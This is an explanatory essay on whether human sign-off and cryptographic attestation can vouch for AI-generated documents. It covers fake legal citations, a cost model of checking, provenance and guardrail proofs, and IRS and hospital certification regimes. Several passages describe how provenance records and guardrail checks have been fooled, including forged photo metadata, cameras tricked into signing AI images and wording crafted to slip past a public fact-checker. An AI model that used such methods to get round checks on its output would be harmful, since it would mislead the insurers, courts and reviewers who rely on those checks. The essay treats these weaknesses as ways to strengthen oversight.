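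An AI that is rarely wrong misleads reviewers less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model gave pathologists a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, and led them to abandon a right answer for its wrong one in only 12. A hospital could reasonably be satisfied with that result, but it would be relying mainly on the model's accuracy, and the pathologist's signature would be little evidence of how well she checks.

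### Is there time to look?

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, but careful checking also takes time.

Tate and Yang write in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that someone using AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which then takes an expert hours to review. They say the reviewer's share of the work has grown from about 20% to more than 80%. These figures are impressions from an industry panel, not measurements. Some reviewers cope by letting documents through.

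### When does checking pay?

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *e* the chance that the document contains an error the check would catch, *d* the chance that somebody else would later find that error, and *P* what the signer would then lose. A signer who cares only about money checks when

*c* < *e* × *d* × *P*.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour and a document takes half an hour to check, so the cost of checking, *c*, is $100. One document in 20 contains an error she would catch. If she misses it, there is a 40% chance that someone else finds it, which would cost her $10,000 in fines, unpaid work and lost clients. Signing without reading therefore costs her an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $10,000, or $200, which is more than the cost of checking, so she checks.

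If she caught only 40% of the errors, about the rate in the coding experiment, *e* would fall to 2% and the check would save her just $80, which is not enough to justify her time. Signers who are bad at spotting errors therefore have less reason to look for them.

Now suppose she is good at spotting errors but has 400 documents to sign in a week. If the figures for each document stayed the same, checking them all would still be worthwhile, because $40,000 of checking would save $80,000 in expected penalties. But those figures change with so many documents to sign.

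Checking all 400 takes 200 hours. If she has 40 hours, she can check 80 documents. Suppose each further hour costs $500, because she has to turn away clients or pay someone at short notice. Each extra check then costs $250 but saves only $200, so she signs the other 320 documents unread.

The court and the opposing lawyers may be just as overwhelmed. If their chance of finding an error falls from 40% to 10%, a check saves only $50, and she reads none of the 400.

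A judge might also treat the whole batch as one lapse. The 400 unread documents would contain about 20 errors, and someone would almost certainly find at least one. But one $10,000 penalty would still be much less than the $40,000 cost of checking. If the judge instead took away her licence after finding eight bad documents, checking would probably be worth it again.

The model leaves out conscience and loyalty to clients, which lead many lawyers to check even when checking isn't in their own interest. It also treats the AI's error rate as fixed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows why a better tool may not solve the problem at first.

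Lijo's worker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and ten minutes to fix it. An error that slips through wastes ten hours, so catching it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an existing error, so it is worthwhile only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or 0.85%, contain one. If the tool's error rate is higher than that, the worker keeps checking until errors remain in only 0.85% of drafts. A better tool therefore saves checking time without improving the final work, until it is so good that the worker stops checking altogether.

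Lijo counts the full loss from an uncaught error, no matter who bears it. If the signer bears only a tenth of that loss, or 60 minutes, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises to 5/50. She can then rationally sign a tool's drafts without reading them, even if one in ten is wrong.

The signer also has to know how often the tool is wrong. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the error rate in the drafts it was checking was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used software rather than people, but people face the same problem, and learning the true rate takes work. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

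### What the count of fake citations shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of what happens when lawyers and litigants don't check AI output. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The total rose from 1,455 in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

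The legal data company Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. People without lawyers accounted for more, 885 of the 1,492 US entries. They also account for most entries in a British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), at 64% compared with 18% for lawyers, but Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

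The total keeps growing, but new cases have slowed. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. He attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI, but free tools have not improved steadily. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase.

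A rising count of court filings with fake citations can't show that certifications fail, because the count also depends on how many people use AI and how often judges notice fakes. Suppose AI-drafted filings grow from 10,000 to 100,000 while a certification rule cuts the share with fake citations from 2% to 0.5%. The number with fake citations still rises from 200 to 500. A drop would be equally weak evidence that the rules work, since better AI could explain it.

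Measuring an error rate requires checking documents that nobody has challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for scientific papers by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated.

There appears to be no published comparison of courts with and without certification rules. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) claims that the courts' fragmented approach has done little to stop fake citations, but the fact that fake citations still appear doesn't establish that.

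Researchers could test this in Florida. Rabb reports that several circuits there required filers to disclose AI use and certify their citations before the statewide rule took effect in June 2026. Researchers could draw random filings from circuits with and without an earlier rule, check every citation, and see whether the difference in the rate of faulty citations shrank after June. Circuits with the worst problems may have adopted rules first, so the researchers would also need filings from before any of the rules.

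Charlotin's database does provide some evidence about *P*. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases, and the median was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers caught with fake citations sometimes still win the case (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). The $10,000 in the example is therefore realistic only if a lawyer loses more from damage to her reputation than from the typical fine.

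### A late brief in Delaware

US federal courts generally require a lawyer from another state to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court. In theory, this gives the court a second person to check filings. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a 2025 case in Florida, an out-of-state lawyer and his local counsel both signed a filing that cited an invented case, and neither had checked the citation.

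In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief containing authorities that AI had made up. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

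There is a good argument for sparing the local lawyer a fine. Lawyers who expect some mercy for admitting mistakes will probably correct them sooner, and a finding of misconduct is itself a penalty. But the draft reached him so late that a careful review might have meant missing the deadline. If other local lawyers expect the same treatment, they have less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier. A judge could reduce the fine for candour without dropping it entirely.

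Other courts expect more of local counsel. Kearney (2026) points out in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc* that local lawyers in Philadelphia swear to make sure their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* reports that a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned local counsel for rubber-stamping in a case where both sides cited non-existent decisions.

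### Do signers only absorb the blame?

Some critics think the signer is mainly there to take the blame. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that organisations keep a named reviewer while the work grows far beyond what she can examine. It suggests asking who would review the additional decisions if use of an AI system increased a hundredfold. If nobody would, the named reviewer is still formally responsible but can no longer do the job. Tate and Yang add that overworked experts may quit, and that the junior staff who replace them may be quicker to trust AI and sign.

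The usual reply is that liability gives firms a reason to build better checks, and some evidence supports this. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California declined to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly fake citation after she promptly corrected the brief and said her firm had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

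A firm can also spread the cost of citation-checking software over more documents than a single signer can. If it pays $20,000 a year for the software and files 400 documents a week for 50 weeks, the software costs $1 per document. Filing more documents makes it harder for a person to read them all, but it lowers the software's cost per document. The software helps only with the kinds of errors it can detect.

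Policies and training are less convincing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing attributed non-existent quotations to real cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

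He was hardly a scapegoat, given his seniority. The critics' case is much stronger when a firm hands a junior lawyer 400 documents. She can't hire help, buy software or move the deadline, so fining her mostly punishes her for her employer's decision. Fining the firm puts pressure on the people who set the workload. In 2025, a federal judge in Colorado imposed a $3,000 sanction on both a lawyer and her firm, according to Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025).

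### Caps, sampling, proof of review and liability

The simplest remedy is to cap how many documents one person may sign. In the example, a limit of 80 a week would leave half an hour for each. But some documents need two minutes and others two days, so a cap works best for repetitive decisions that take similar amounts of time, such as a doctor's review of insurance claims. A firm could also get around the limit by adding signers who don't read the documents, and a cap can't make people better at spotting errors.

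An institution can raise the chance that someone finds an error by checking a random sample of documents. The lawyer in the example read nothing when that chance had fallen to 10%. The court would have to check more than one in nine filings at random to make it worthwhile for her to read her filings again, even at the normal cost of $100.

Few courts have the staff for that, so Liu and colleagues suggest that courts use software to screen filings. In their tests, an agent built on GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation and 84% of misdescribed cases. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. False alarms are a bigger problem. The full paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), reports that the agent caught 84.4% of errors, but its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about three in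 five of its warnings were wrong, so a clerk would have to check each one before anyone accused a lawyer.

Several tools together may catch more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information. Screening software may likewise miss a fact that the filer left out.

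A court could instead ask for proof that the signer reviewed the document. An article in the National Law Review proposes requiring a hyperlink to an authoritative source for every citation. This would expose most invented cases and save the judge's time, but a link doesn't prove that anyone read the case, and an AI agent can add it. Records of how long a signer had the document open are also easy to fake, but they could expose someone who signed within seconds of opening it.

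A firm could get better proof that its signers check documents by planting known mistakes in drafts, counting how many the signers catch, and removing the rest before filing. This might also keep signers alert, if larger studies confirm the brief improvement that followed a visible failure in the coding experiment. Courts could ask firms for the results after a bad filing, much as an audit inspector might ask how a firm tested its tools.

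Making vendors liable would place responsibility on the companies best able to reduce errors for all users. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats AI falsehoods as a foreseeable engineering risk, which makes it harder to blame each one solely on the user. Paying for legal software does not currently protect a lawyer from sanctions. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

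If vendors paid the whole cost, lawyers would have even less reason to check, so it would make sense to split it. Vendors could be liable for invented cases, which their software can detect by searching a legal database, and lawyers for real cases that don't support the argument. But it would be hard to prove which product was at fault, since only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases in Charlotin's database name the tool.

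## What could a machine's own attestation prove?

A court that finds an invented citation often can't tell which AI tool produced it, and the lawyer's signature is weak evidence that she checked the citation. Software could attach better evidence to a document automatically. Cryptography can make such an attestation very hard to forge, but it can still be false, so its value depends on exactly what it covers.

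Suppose hail damages Tara Black's roof and she hires a roofer named Dale. He photographs the roof, measures the damage and tells an AI agent to send her insurer an estimate. It lists 600 square feet of shingles at $9 a square foot, or $5,400, and a $600 gutter, for a total of $6,000. A machine's attestation might support any of five claims about it:

- Origin: a particular version of a particular AI system produced the estimate.
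- Authority: Dale allowed the agent to send it.
- Integrity: nobody has changed it since.
- Checks: software ran stated tests on it, such as adding up the figures.
- Truth: hail damaged 600 square feet of Tara's roof, and the repair will cost $6,000.

The insurer mainly wants to know whether the document is true. Cryptography can provide good evidence of the document's origin, authority and integrity, and of the checks performed on it, but it can't establish that the roof is damaged.

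### Hashes, signatures and signed logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing $6,000 to $9,000 in the file gives a completely different one, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. If the insurer gets the original hash from a source it trusts, it can compute the hash of the estimate it received and compare the two to detect any change. This supports integrity, but a hash doesn't identify who made the file, because anyone can compute one.

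A digital signature ties the file to a key. Dale keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. His software signs the estimate's hash with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this file. To connect the key to Dale, the insurer relies on a certificate, in which another organisation vouches that the key is his. The signature is then evidence of authority as well as integrity, unless someone has stolen the key.

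A signed log can record what the agent did, such as opening the photographs and looking up prices. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. The log's operator could still rebuild the chain undetected unless an outsider holds a recent hash. The operator could also leave an event out, or record one that never happened. The log is therefore evidence of those checks only if the insurer has reason to trust whoever wrote it.

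### Which system produced the estimate?

The insurer may want to know the agent's version because an error rate measured on one version may not hold for another. But if the agent's own software signs a statement of its version, the insurer is trusting the software it wants to verify. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and wants to add the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

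His design uses a security chip that stores hashes of the software, including the AI model, as the computer loads it. The chip signs those hashes together with a hash of the agent's recorded result and a fresh random number from whoever is checking. A separate verifier compares the software hashes with approved values, and the random number makes it possible to detect a reused signature.

Sokolov tested the design on an emulated chip. The verifier accepted a genuine result, flagged a swapped model, detected a reused answer and rejected an altered outcome. He ran the test on one workstation, with an invented agent record and a stand-in value for the model. It shows that the steps work together, but not that real hardware would resist an attacker. With a real chip, the insurer would also have to trust its manufacturer.

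Hardware attestation is usually unavailable for models used over the internet, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). A checker can instead run the same model on the same input and compare the answers, but many models give different answers to the same input. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's internals. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reports that these proofs take tens of seconds for small image-recognition models and still require a lot of computation for large generative ones. A model provider could also sign its outputs, but *AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to do this, says that its attestations do not prove which exact model ran or rule out hidden prompts.

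Some text also carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. EU transparency rules led Anthropic to watermark text its models generate, according to Masnick (2026). But *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by a Microsoft team (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark. Detection also works less well on short passages, so it would be unreliable for a one-page estimate that Dale has edited.

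### Who authorised it?

Dale could sign each estimate after reading it, but then the agent would save him less time. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that Dale instead sign a mandate in advance, modelled on the contract of that name in Italian law. The mandate might let the agent send estimates of up to $10,000 to three named insurers until the end of March.

A program between the agent and the outside world checks every action against the mandate. It allows the action, holds it for Dale's confirmation or blocks it, and it blocks anything the mandate doesn't cover. No AI model takes part in this decision. The program also records each decision in a log whose entries are linked by hashes. If Dale's agent hands work to another agent, it can pass on only the same powers or narrower ones.

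The design draws on the EU's eIDAS regulation. Dale could sign the mandate with a qualified signature, which legally counts as a handwritten one. A qualified trust service provider, a company that EU authorities supervise, could periodically timestamp the log so that the law would presume its integrity, but someone could still suppress an entry between timestamps. Racioppi says the system is under construction and gives performance targets but no results. The service that would issue sealed log extracts for legal proceedings was still under discussion with a partner.

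A mandate can show that Dale allowed estimates of this kind, but not that he believes this one. Similarly, when Tara's agent ticked the perjury box for her, the tick didn't show that she believed the statement. Racioppi writes that the system "bounds authority, not competence". If Dale's agent misreads 60 square feet as 600, for example, the estimate rises from $1,140 to $6,000 but is still within the limit.

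### Has anyone changed the photographs?

Dale's photographs may carry provenance records. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows the standard signs a record of how it took the picture, along with a hash of the image. Editing software can add signed entries about later changes.

In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that automated decisions, including those on insurance claims, should rest on authenticated images. He is an executive at Truepic, which sells the technology, though he concedes that it is not a complete solution.

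The current standard is not secure enough for that role. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The standard lets cameras leave some data outside the signature's protection. The researchers also replaced a photograph's timestamp undetected. With both changes, someone could make a picture of a ruined roof in another town appear to have been taken at Tara's address the day after the storm. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or financial disclosures. The January 2026 version of the standard includes some of their suggestions, but they say the April version addressed none of their concerns.

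Attackers have also made approved cameras sign fakes. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture whose record identifies it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app. That app held the highest security rating the C2PA programme defined at the time.

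Most genuine photographs have no provenance record. Canon (2026) began offering its provenance system to news organisations in May, for two camera models. Anyone can strip a record out, so a checker who wanted to deter removal would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). For now, that would cast suspicion on honest claimants with older phones. The policy may become fairer after January 2028, when a California law will require makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state to offer provenance records as an option.

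Even a flawless record would not prove that the claim is true. Dale could use an approved camera to photograph a neighbour's roof, or a printed picture of one. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped to found the C2PA, warn that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true".

### Did the software run the checks?

Dale's agent might come with a promise that a fact-checking program reviews everything it writes. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, developed a way to prove that such a program ran. The developer runs a publicly available checking program in an isolated part of a cloud server. That part of the server signs a statement containing hashes of the program, the request and the response. Anyone can compare the program's hash in the statement with the hash of the public code.

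The researchers altered the checking code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification detected every change. The protection made responses 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

The proof is only as useful as the program that ran. One tested program, an open-source fact-checker that searches the web, flagged 81% of false items but also 39% of true ones. Out of 100 false items, 19 would pass with valid proof that the check took place. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and look for wording that gets through. Nor can a web search establish facts that aren't online, such as how many of Tara's shingles are broken.

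In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes proving that the agent's action itself satisfies a formal rule. His method turns the rule into an expression that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive when it doesn't. For example, "*A* equals *B*" becomes (*A* − *B*)². To require both of two conditions, he adds their expressions, because two non-negative numbers sum to zero only if both are zero. To require at least one, he multiplies the expressions.

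If *S* is the cost of the shingles on Dale's estimate and *T* is the total, the rule that the arithmetic is right becomes

(600 × 9 − *S*)² + (*S* + 600 − *T*)² = 0.

With *S* = 5,400 and *T* = 6,000, the left side is zero. If the agent wrote a total of $6,900 instead, the left side would be 810,000, and the agent could not produce a valid proof. A cryptographic proof system would let the insurer confirm that the left side is zero without redoing the calculation, even if some of the numbers are secret.

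The insurer can add up an estimate itself, so the method would be more useful for long calculations or confidential data. Suppose the insurer accepts estimates only if Dale marks up the shingles by no more than 20%. He could prove that he meets the rule without revealing what he paid. But the proof would show only that some cost satisfies the rule, so he could make one up unless the rule also required his supplier's signature on it. Gabbay worked out the mathematics and small examples, such as calculating powers, but has not yet built a practical system. He also notes that a certificate can't show that the rule itself is good.

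The supplier could provide evidence directly under a protocol called Sello, which Figuera (2026) describes in *Notarized Agents*. When Dale's agent looks up the price of shingles, the supplier's server signs a receipt containing hashes of the question and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only Dale can read it, then adds it to a public log. The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the supplier's key.

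Figuera wrote working code and tested it on a laptop with a simulated log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, so computing time is unlikely to prevent adoption. The harder problem is that suppliers have little reason to issue receipts, and none did when he wrote the paper. The receipts can also give an incomplete picture. A log's operator might return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and a supplier could collude with the agent's operator. If the agent checked four suppliers, Dale could show the insurer only the receipt with the highest price.

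### Is the roof really damaged?

The proposal that comes closest to answering this question relies on people and organisations other than Dale. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should have to collect evidence from independent sources before it takes a consequential action. The proposal is modelled on how institutions already control powerful professionals. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid registration and a check for dangerous interactions, whatever her reasoning.

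In Tara's case, the agent could request a $6,000 payment, and the insurer's system would issue a unique number for the request. The agent would then need signed statements from the policy database confirming that Tara was covered, from a weather service confirming that hail fell at her address, and from an inspector confirming that the inspector saw the damage. Each statement would include the request number and an expiry time, so nobody could reuse an inspector's report on another house. A program would check the signatures, numbers and dates, apply a fixed rule, and refuse payment if anything was missing.

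Salfeld-Nebgen published a proof-of-concept program and worked through two examples, prescribing a drug and releasing new software, but he has not reported a trial. He acknowledges that the program verifies that a source signed a statement, not that the statement is true. The inspector's signature would still be valid if she never climbed the ladder. If she only looked at Dale's photographs, the insurer would mistakenly believe it had two sources of evidence about the damage when both relied on the same photographs.

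The design is still sound, because Dale would now have to deceive or bribe someone else. The IRS benefits from the same separation because Tara's employers report her wages independently of her. But the insurer learns about the roof from the inspection. Cryptography protects the inspector's report from tampering and reuse, but someone still has to pay to send her.

### Why mathematical proofs are different

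Readers of a computer-checked mathematical proof don't have to inspect each step or trust the author, who may be an AI system with a long record of mistakes. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, which anyone can run again, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers still have to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem, as written, means what they think it does. Such a proof is probably the nearest thing to the "self-validating" AI evidence that some commenters on Rule 707 imagined.

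A proof checker could confirm that the wages on Tara's tax return add up, but not that her employers paid them. If she left out cash earnings, the return would be false even if every calculation were correct. Omitting a fact about the world can make a tax return or an insurance claim false, but not a theorem with a valid proof.

An institution can recheck only parts of some documents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that programs can verify much of what AI agents produce in software engineering, but legal work needs a qualified person's assessment. An institution could reasonably accept a machine's attestation for the parts it can recheck and ask a person to vouch for the rest.

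### What would have to stand behind the machine?

An AI system can't lose money or face prosecution for signing a false estimate, as a roofer can, so an insurer that accepted a machine's attestation in place of a roofer's would need a company it could sue when the attestation was wrong. *AEX* acknowledges that a valid attestation from a dishonest issuer shows only that the issuer signed it.

EU law already makes trust service providers liable for harm they cause by intentionally or negligently breaching their duties, and it presumes that a qualified provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. These rules would help the insurer if a provider issued Dale's certificate to an impostor, but not if the real Dale signed a false estimate. In that case, the insurer would need the agent's vendor to accept liability for the estimate's content, or at least for the checks it promised to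 run.

The insurer would also need to know how often the attestation is wrong. Suppose an inspection costs $200 and always exposes a false claim, which would otherwise cost the insurer $3,000. Inspecting every roof saves money only if more than one claim in 15 is false. If 1% of the claims with a machine attestation are false, skipping the inspection saves the insurer $200 per claim and loses it an average of $30.

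That 1% could change quickly, though. Honest mistakes may stay at a steady rate, but a fraudster who finds a way past the checks can reuse it and tell others. An independent tester should therefore try to fool the system as well as measure its ordinary errors, and the insurer should keep inspecting some roofs at random.

Finally, the issuer must be able to revoke an attestation or key, and the insurer's software must detect the revocation. Nikon's case shows how this can fail. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), photographers who already had certificates when Nikon suspended its service could keep signing images as long as they didn't connect their cameras to its cloud service. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate behind the AI-generated image, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one checking tool still accepted the signature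 and another rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional.

A revocation rule must also cover documents signed before anyone noticed the problem. Figuera would reject receipts that entered the public log after the revocation time and keep earlier ones valid. Using the log's clock stops a thief from backdating a forgery. But if someone steals a supplier's key on 3 March and the supplier revokes it on 10 March, forgeries logged before the revocation are still accepted. The insurer would need a record of which payments relied on that key to be able to reopen them.

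Records must also stay verifiable for as long as the institution may need them. American auditors, for example, must keep their workpapers for seven years. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state. The image passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

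## What have acceptance conditions achieved before?

A supplier has little reason to sign receipts for an AI agent's price checks if nobody asks for them. An institution can give it one by refusing documents made without such a feature, or by paying only for work done with approved tools. US agencies have attached conditions like these to tax software, hospital records and drug companies' computer systems. The conditions had clear effects where an agency tested for something automatically or paid for it, but did much less for security and quality, which agencies rarely checked.

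### How the IRS approves e-file firms and software

No statute expressly lets the IRS license the firms that file returns electronically. Its lawyers infer that power from general provisions on administering the tax laws and prescribing the form of returns, according to *Taxpayer Information* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Few preparers can work without the IRS's permission. Those who expect to file 11 or more returns a year generally have to file electronically, according to IRS guidance on the website of Tax Notes, a tax publisher.

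A firm that applies to the IRS to e-file must name the people responsible for its e-filing. Each must be at least 18 and a US citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents show their credentials, and everyone else gives fingerprints for an FBI background check. The IRS also checks whether these people have filed their own returns and paid their own tax. If it finds no problem, it issues the identification number the firm needs to file electronically.

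Companies that only write tax software do not undergo the background checks, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's report *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026). Their products must pass a test instead. For 2025 returns, the test includes six invented Form 1040s, according to the IRS's *Assurance Testing System (ATS) Guidelines for Modernized e-File (MeF) Individual Tax Returns* (2025). The developer's software completes the returns and transmits them. An IRS employee then checks the calculations against the agency's answers and confirms that the agency's system can read the files, according to the IRS's *How tax preparation software is approved for electronic filing*.

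Developers can resubmit a test return as often as they need to clear its errors. They also choose which forms their products support, and they do their own testing of situations that the few published examples don't cover. Approval therefore shows that a product can complete those examples and send them in a readable form. A product that wrongly deducts Roth IRA contributions could pass unless one of the examples included such a contribution.

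### Security rules that nobody could enforce

Since 2010 the IRS has also attached security and privacy duties to e-filing, set out in its *E-file security, privacy and business standards mandate*. Most apply only to online providers, the companies whose products let people prepare and file their own returns. These companies must encrypt taxpayers' data, hire an outside firm to scan their systems for weaknesses every week, and have an approved organisation certify that they comply with their privacy policies. They must also block the bulk filing of fraudulent returns and register their web addresses publicly in the United States. But every e-file firm must report a security breach by the next business day after confirming it.

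The companies pay for all this, but in 2019 GAO found the IRS did little to check whether they complied. Each year the IRS asked online providers whether they met each standard, and they generally answered yes. Officials said the companies could easily send in their weekly scan results, but that the office in charge had no staff to review them.

In 2018, IRS agents visited about 650 of more than 325,000 e-file firms, or roughly one in 500. They almost never visited software companies. Agents could see whether a filing cabinet was locked or a password was visible, but they lacked the expertise to judge a firm's computer security.

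The rules also went out of date. In 2010 the IRS set a minimum level of encryption that, by 2019, the government's standards institute advised against because of its known weaknesses. The IRS revised its handbook in 2020, but its web page on the standards still gives the old minimum.

Voluntary commitments went further than the rules. Fifteen software companies, which together transmitted 98.8% of electronic returns in 2018, had certified that they followed a shared list of security controls that would eventually number about 140. GAO wanted the IRS to make the list compulsory for every tax software company, but the IRS said it needed explicit authority from Congress. GAO disagreed, and it has a good argument, since the IRS already imposes security rules on online providers. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026.

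The background checks have gaps too. TIGTA randomly sampled 138 responsible officials from applications that the IRS accepted between January 2022 and March 2025, and found unresolved problems with 14. Eight had unfiled returns or unpaid tax, five had criminal records that the IRS had not dealt with or had never been able to check because it lacked fingerprints, and one had unverified citizenship. TIGTA estimates that about 9,700 people in the programme have similar problems, though the true number could be between about 5,400 and 15,600.

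TIGTA's *The Information Collected by Online Providers and Shared With Third Parties* (2024) examined how four software companies asked customers for permission to share their tax data. All four used the required format and met the rules on electronic signatures. But none clearly stated the purpose of the sharing and exactly who would receive the data, which the regulations also require, so customers who signed couldn't tell what they were agreeing to. The IRS had no process for checking the forms.

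Software testing gives the IRS returns that its computers can read. It is much less clear whether the security rules have protected taxpayers. Preparers and software companies reported 212 serious breaches in 2017 and 336 in 2018, but the IRS had only just started collecting these figures and most firms did not yet have to report, so the increase could simply reflect better reporting.

### Paying hospitals to use certified records

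In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), which offered hospitals and doctors extra money for using better software. The money came through Medicare and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. To qualify, a hospital had to use certified electronic health record software and show that it was making "meaningful use" of it, for example by entering prescriptions electronically. To get a product certified, its vendor had to attest that it met the government's criteria, and the product had to pass tests by an accredited outside body.

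Hospitals received a full payment in the first year they qualified, then 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount in the next three, according to Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. Taxpayers therefore bore much of the cost, although advanced systems generally cost a hospital more than $10 million. Hospitals that failed to qualify had to pay for their own systems and, from October 2014, also faced lower Medicare payments.

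Only short-term acute care hospitals could get the payments for adopting electronic records, so Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) summarises their findings. Among eligible hospitals, the yearly increase in adoption went from 3.2 percentage points before the payments to 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The yearly increase grew by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals, and the researchers attributed this difference to the programme.

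That estimate is right only if both groups would have sped up equally without the money, and they might not have. Psychiatric hospitals, for instance, were ineligible, and only 15% of them had even a basic system by 2015, according to *Exploring association between certified EHRs adoption and patient experience*. But they had other reasons to hold back, such as the confidentiality of psychiatric care and notes that don't fit easily into standard fields.

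Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different method, estimating how adoption by independent hospitals responded to the size of the payment each could expect. Adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, but they calculated that without the programme it would still have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. Since the government also paid hospitals that already had the software or would soon have bought it, each additional adoption cost about $48 million.

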